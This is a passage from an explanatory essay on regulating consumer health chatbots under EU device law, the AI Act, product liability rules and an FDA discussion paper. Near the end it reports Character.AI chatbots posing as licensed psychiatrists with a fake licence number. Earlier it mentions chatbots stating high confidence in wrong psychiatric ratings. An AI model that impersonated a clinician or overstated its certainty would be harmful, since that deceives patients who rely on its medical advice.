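The doctor's tool for the man with chest tightness is a medical device under the MDR. If its maker intends it for possible heart attacks, it would probably be in class IIb or III under Rule 11. A notified body must assess it, so it will also be a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. The doctor's ability to check the tool's reasoning matters for safety but does not exempt the tool from these rules.

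Mostly the same rules apply to the symptom checker. It might also count as an emergency triage system under Annex III. If another company supplies the underlying model, Article 25 requires a written agreement in which that company gives the symptom checker's maker the information and technical access it needs.

The general chatbot is probably not a medical device if its maker keeps medical claims out of its marketing. The man would be entitled to know that he is talking to a machine, and the model's developer would have its documentation and systemic-risk duties. Nobody would have to show before release that the chatbot handles chest pain safely. If he asked his doctor instead and the doctor typed the question into the same chatbot, the legal position would be less clear. One improvised question probably does not change the product's intended purpose, but a clinic that adopted the chatbot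 for this work might well change it.

### The timetable as of December 2026

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products such as medical devices, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone the duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

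That deal is now law. Parliament approved it in June, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of publication and 27 July as the date it took effect, six days before the first deadline. The final text has these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
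| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models began to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI began to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device makers can skip AI Act duties that duplicate other law |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III systems, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices and other listed products |

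A symptom checker that counted as both a device and an emergency triage system would have two possible starting dates. The final text requires its maker to follow the procedure in device law but does not explicitly specify which date applies, so the cautious assumption is the earlier one.

A high-risk system lawfully sold before the relevant date is also exempt from the high-risk duties until the company significantly changes its design. A symptom checker launched in July 2028 could therefore avoid these duties for as long as its design stayed much the same, though the MDR would still apply. The exemption may be short for a product built on a language model, since developers replace these models often, but the regulation does not say whether a new model is a significant change.

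### The plan to make device law the main regime

The postponement did not settle how the AI Act and device law should fit together. On 16 December 2025, the Commission had proposed a wider revision of the MDR and the IVDR, which covers laboratory tests, to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers, according to the European Parliament (2025). One provision would move both laws from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B.

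The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, but almost none of the Act applies to products under Section B. As Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains, under the proposal AI devices would no longer have to meet the high-risk requirements unless a later Commission act imposed specific ones. The proposal would also relax Rule 11 for some lower-risk software, and software that no longer needed a notified body would not meet the test in Article 6(1) in any case.

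The main argument for the move is that companies would otherwise have to prove the same things twice. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the association says a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. The cost would be hardest on small companies, and the European Commission says small and medium-sized firms make up around 90% of the industry.

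The AI Act and the medical device rules overlap in risk management, quality systems and paperwork. But the association overstates the case when it describes a separate procedure, because the AI Act makes its requirements part of the device assessment. Usually one notified body checks that the maker meets both sets of requirements.

The argument against the move is that device law was not written with AI in mind. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union lists the risks that the AI Act's requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. The MDR requires software to be reliable and secure, so some of these protections would remain. But it has no close equivalent to the AI Act's detailed rules on training data, automatic logs and human oversight. These rules matter for chatbots because their errors can depend on how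 a patient words a question or on whose experiences are missing from the data. Patients would lose those protections until the Commission wrote replacements.

In an interview with Medical Device Network (2026), Gilbert welcomed the idea of bringing the AI requirements into the MDR but said it was unclear when or whether this would happen. Gilbert expects a disorderly transition.

Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to make the same move through the Omnibus. The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and its position prevailed, as MedTech Europe acknowledges. The final regulation moved only machinery to Section B. For devices, it requires the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law gives equal or better protection. This seems a better way to deal with duplication, because someone has to show that the protection exists elsewhere before a duty is removed.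 But companies may not know which duties they can skip until August 2027.

The device-law revision is still before the legislature. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected it to become the main forum for settling the question. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies that earn money from independent checks, criticised the result the same day. It warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept some form of exemption. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had reported in November that Parliament would vote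 on the reform in December. The Council must also agree before anything changes, so medical devices remain in Section A for now.

None of this would change the legal position of a general chatbot, because both versions of the rules apply only to products that are already medical devices.

### Liability for harm from 9 December 2026

The new Product Liability Directive applies after someone has been injured. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Harm can include medically recognised psychological damage. A company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service.

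A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use as well as how the maker presents it, which is a wider test than intended purpose. OpenAI would struggle to argue that health questions are unforeseeable, given its own usage figures. A clear warning would still help the company's case, since it affects how much safety a user is entitled to expect.

Proving a defect in a language model is difficult, but the directive gives claimants some help. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

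A court must also presume a product defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, but this presumption is less useful against general chatbots. The maker of a symptom checker that skipped the required assessment by a notified body could face it. The maker of a general chatbot isn't subject to device rules, so the man with chest tightness would have a harder case against that maker even if both products gave him the same wrong answer.

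It is also uncertain whether a wrong answer counts as a product defect. The directive's recitals say that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the physical paper. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information in the same sense. But a chatbot's software produces the advice itself, while a newspaper only carries advice that somebody else wrote, so a harmful chatbot answer is easier to describe as a fault in how the product works.

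## Should consumer chatbots face medical-device rules?

The case for device rules depends on three claims: that companies offering chatbots that give personal health advice intend them for medical use, regardless of their disclaimers; that review before sale could catch the errors that matter; and that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Someone could accept one claim and reject the others. For example, a chatbot might legally be a device even if the FDA has no good way to test it.

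### Does a disclaimer settle what a chatbot is for?

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argued for the first claim in their May 2026 article for the Petrie-Flom Center. They focus on the product's design as evidence that the FDA could weigh against OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health. People will ask the chatbot about a lingering cough or a blemish to save the time and expense of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI leaves out guardrails that would stop them, Martin and Peile argue, that design choice is evidence of what the company intends.

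Stephen Gilbert and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 *Nature Medicine* article, *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices*. They argued that chatbots used in patient care fall under device law, and that the models of the time were too unreliable to win approval.

The usual reply is that foreseeable use is not the same as intended use. The publisher of a home medical guide knows that readers will diagnose themselves with it, and a search engine will show pages about heart attacks to anyone who types in the symptoms. Neither product is a medical device, but the design argument alone would make both of them devices, because they have no guardrails against self-diagnosis.

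Martin and Peile answer this by contrasting ChatGPT Health with WebMD, a website of general medical articles, because the chatbot tailors its output to the user's own records and so appears to apply medical knowledge to that person. This seems a better argument than the one about guardrails. It is strongest for health versions that read records. It is weaker for a general chatbot that has only what the user types, though a few typed details are enough to produce a personal answer. The comparison with search engines is also less reassuring than it used to be, now that search engines write their own answers.

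Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, published in December 2025, defends a narrower group of products, mental health chatbots such as Ash and Wysa. According to the article, they offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises but don't evaluate users or tailor medical interventions to them. It contrasts them with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that the FDA regulates because their makers sell them as treatments. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to a chatbot that assesses a user's symptoms and advises whether care can wait until morning.

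### Could review before sale catch the errors that matter?

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from 18 August 2026, is the closest thing to an official plan for such a review. It sets no policy and is not even draft guidance. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

The FDA's discussion paper also doesn't settle which chatbots are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA acknowledges "some or all" of the generative AI functions now used in health care may fall outside the focus of its oversight, without identifying which ones. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device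 Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider a tool's realistic outputs as well as their own marketing claims when deciding whether it is a device.

#### The two axes

The FDA is considering rating each function on two axes. The first is whether the function gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts entirely on its own. The second is how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

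*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain rates high, even though the software only provides words. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat rates lower than software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

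The FDA uses "directiveness" to mean how strongly an output steers the user towards a particular action, and treats it as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words like "should" and "recommend". The FDA also says that a line such as "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive.

Suppose the man with chest tightness receives this invented answer: "At your age this is often muscle strain or reflux, so it's reasonable to rest tonight and see how you feel. Talk to your doctor if it continues." The FDA has not rated this answer, but it would probably count as directing action because it gives him a plan for the night, even without the word "should". An error could have severe consequences because he could be having a heart attack. The answer's last sentence hardly helps, since it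 tells him to call a doctor later. A list of possible causes would be less directive, but a mistake in it could still be serious.

A chatbot can give the list first and the plan four messages later. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA raises this problem and is considering whether advice to patients carries more risk because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

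The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the axes measure risk and don't determine whether a product is a device. A general chatbot's answer about chest pain could therefore rate near the top for severity even if device law doesn't cover the chatbot.

#### Testing a chatbot like a doctor

Nobody could test a chatbot on every possible question, just as no examiner tests doctors on every patient they might meet. The FDA is therefore considering a competency assessment loosely modelled on medical training. It would test the finished product as well as the underlying model.

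The assessment would start with benchmarking, which means running the product through large sets of test cases outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, including whether the product recognises emergencies, asks follow-up questions, admits uncertainty and gives consistent answers when the wording changes. Clinical confirmation would follow, using one or more of five methods:

- running the product on inputs from past patients;
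- running it in a working clinic without letting its outputs affect care;
- having trained actors play patients;
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases;
- conducting a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

This kind of benchmarking could have caught several failures researchers have already found. Testers who varied the wording would probably have noticed that ChatGPT Health's suicide alert disappeared when a case included normal laboratory values. A calibration test, which checks whether a product's confidence matches its accuracy, would have shown that chatbots reported high confidence in wrong psychiatric ratings.

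It is less likely to catch errors in how people use the chatbot, such as leaving out details, as participants did in the Oxford-led trial. Testing with actors would come closer to real use, but actors know which illness they are portraying, while a patient at home may not know that his arm pain matters. It would be hard to evaluate a consumer chatbot properly without a prospective study of ordinary users.

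The breadth of general chatbots also makes device rules hard to apply. One benchmark element checks whether a product stays within its scope, which makes sense for a tool that adjusts insulin doses, but a general chatbot's scope has almost no limits. The FDA's experience so far is with much narrower products. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc's language-model product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, and describes it as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. Both accounts may be roughly right if the protocol makes the medical decisions, but either way UpDoc's product is a poor precedent for ChatGPT.

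Someone must also decide which answers pass. The FDA suggests comparing a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). But doctors disagree about borderline cases, as they did about the asthma case behind most of ChatGPT Health's reported emergency errors. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticises the FDA for not explaining how developers of such variable products should set their design requirements. The pass marks are supposed to follow from those requirements.

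#### Models that change after release

A chatbot that passes review in March may run on a different model by June. Its maker may also change its hidden instructions, the sources it searches or its safety filters, and any of these changes could alter its medical advice.

The FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. A company could also describe planned changes and then make them without a new submission. This procedure already exists for other devices, but Hall Render doubts that developers can specify changes to generative AI in enough detail beforehand.

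The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a firm that sells help with such monitoring, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a product, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

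The exchange works less well for consumer chatbots than for hospital software, because a hospital can compare a tool's output with what happened to the patient. If the man with chest tightness goes to bed and dies, the chatbot company may see only that the conversation ended. Clinicians who review conversations could still spot obviously dangerous advice, but monitoring would often miss how much harm it did.

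Review before sale could therefore remove some serious, repeatable failures. But it could not show that a general chatbot gives safe answers to whatever people ask, and approval might lead some users to think it does.

### Would the benefit exceed the cost?

Reason's first objection is the expense. A company pays $11,423 a year to register with the FDA, and must also prepare evidence of performance, risk-management plans and post-sale reports. The fee would matter to a start-up but hardly to OpenAI or Google. The evidence costs far more, and Innolitics, which otherwise welcomes the FDA's plan, says the studies required before sale can bankrupt a company. Device rules could therefore drive out smaller competitors and leave the largest chatbots in place, much as WHO's experts feared.

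Delay would affect large companies too. If each new model needed review, users might spend months with an older, less accurate one. The wait would be shorter if companies could get planned changes approved in advance, provided the FDA accepted broad plans.

The most serious objection to medical-device rules is that people would lose access to help. An article in Reason points out that mental health chatbots are cheap and available at any hour, while millions of Americans face a shortage of providers. It cites a 51% fall in depressive symptoms among users of a chatbot called Therabot, and a ten-week study by the makers of Ash in which 72% of users reported less loneliness. The Ash figure is weak evidence, since the company ran the study itself and the article mentions no comparison group. The Therabot result is more interesting, but it is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that these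 chatbots don't treat anything. A product that can show such an effect on depression also looks like a good candidate for FDA clearance.

Reason argues that companies are already raising their own standards, for example by consulting mental health professionals about how their models respond to distress. Such efforts have some value, but a company that had consulted these professionals still made the product that gave erratic suicide alerts in January 2026.

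Martin and Peile think bad advice puts poorer users at the greatest risk, because they are more likely to word a question in a way that produces an error and have a stronger financial reason to believe an answer that nothing is wrong. But poorer users may also benefit most from free advice, since they may otherwise get none.

A general chatbot's maker might respond to device rules by blocking personal health questions. How much people would lose depends on what they would do instead. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care people would probably get without it, including no care. The Oxford-led trial suggests that, on that comparison, people would have lost little accuracy if its three models had been blocked, since users did no better with them than with their usual sources. If newer models help people more, people would lose more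 when they are blocked, and the case for strict rules would be weaker.

Nobody has measured that trade-off for current chatbots. The benefits seem most likely to outweigh the drawbacks for products that companies promote for health and that give personal, urgent advice. The case is much harder to make for every health question people might ask a general chatbot.

### What the comments disagree about

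The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies. Much of the disagreement is about how to regulate generative AI once it counts as a device, which matters to a general chatbot only if the FDA decides that the chatbot is a device.

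Some of these disputes predate the paper. In *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, Al-Faruque (2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby group, called the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. More contentiously, provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports this demand and the groups' argument that the makers are best placed to evaluate the devices. The groups have an interest in this, since doctors may be held responsible if the makers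 are not. Their argument is even stronger for a consumer chatbot, where no doctor is involved.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes for managing risk but opposes using them to assign products to legal classes. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device at all. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise rate similar products differently. It warns that sharp lines between categories would encourage companies to design products to fall into a favorable category rather than to reduce risk. A chatbot maker could, for instance, replace a clear instruction to go to hospital with a vague list of possible causes, which would be less directive but also less safe.

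The Chamber disagrees with treating a function as riskier simply because a patient uses it. It argues, fairly, that a tool that collects questions for a future appointment poses much less risk than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The Chamber says the rating should reflect urgency and whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. These criteria don't make the chest-pain answer look any safer, because the man's question is urgent and nobody reviews the answer.

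The Chamber and the FDA do agree that sending people to hospital unnecessarily is also an error. If regulators punished only missed emergencies, companies could avoid penalties by having their chatbots tell everyone to go to the emergency department.

### Alternatives to device rules

Other laws already apply to some chatbots, whether or not they count as medical devices. Martin and Peile count more than 200 state AI statutes across 48 states, mostly narrow laws on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. The future of these statutes is uncertain because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that authorises the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

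#### Posing as a licensed clinician

In May 2026, Pennsylvania used an older kind of law to sue the company behind Character.AI, a service on which people create and talk to invented characters. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports that a state investigator searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters, including one described as a doctor of psychiatry. According to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*, a character called Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania. When the investigator asked whether it could do an assessment for prescribing antidepressants, it replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. The state also says the chatbot gave a fake licence number.

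Pennsylvania has asked a court to stop Character.AI's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice, according to the state's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. The state argues that this conduct violates its Medical Practice Act, which bars people without a licence from practising medicine.

Laws of this kind can apply to a chatbot whatever its intended use, and a false licence is much easier to prove than a bad diagnosis. But they don't require accuracy. A general chatbot that says it is an AI and then wrongly tells the man to go to bed has not posed as anyone. Pennsylvania's case could have wider effects if the court held that giving personal medical advice is itself the unlicensed practice of medicine. But the court may never need to decide that question, because the fake licence gives it a simpler ground.

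#### Consumer protection

Consumer-protection law lets officials act against companies that deceive people or treat them unfairly. Kentucky used its law in a separate action against Character.AI, alleging that the company exposed minors to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). Texas has opened an investigation into Character.AI chatbots that pose as mental health professionals.

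These laws could apply to a company that exaggerated its chatbot's accuracy, hid known dangers or misused medical records people uploaded. They apply less clearly to ordinary mistakes. If a company truthfully says that its chatbot makes errors, one wrong answer about chest pain is probably not a deception. Officials could argue that releasing a product with a known and avoidable danger is unfair, but they would need evidence of a pattern of errors, and they usually start investigating after people complain.

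#### Liability

A lawsuit can directly address the harm from one wrong answer, and the outcome need not depend on how the maker intended the chatbot to be used. The threat of damages also gives a company a reason to fix errors that no regulator has noticed. The EU's new product liability rules may make such claims easier, but WHO warned that a patient in the United States might receive no compensation.

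Even under favourable rules, the man's family would have to find the conversation and show that he would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had answered differently. Small harms, such as a week's delay in treating an infection, would rarely justify the expense of a lawsuit. A company that fears lawsuits over missed emergencies may also send far more people to hospital than need to go, because people sent there needlessly are unlikely to sue.
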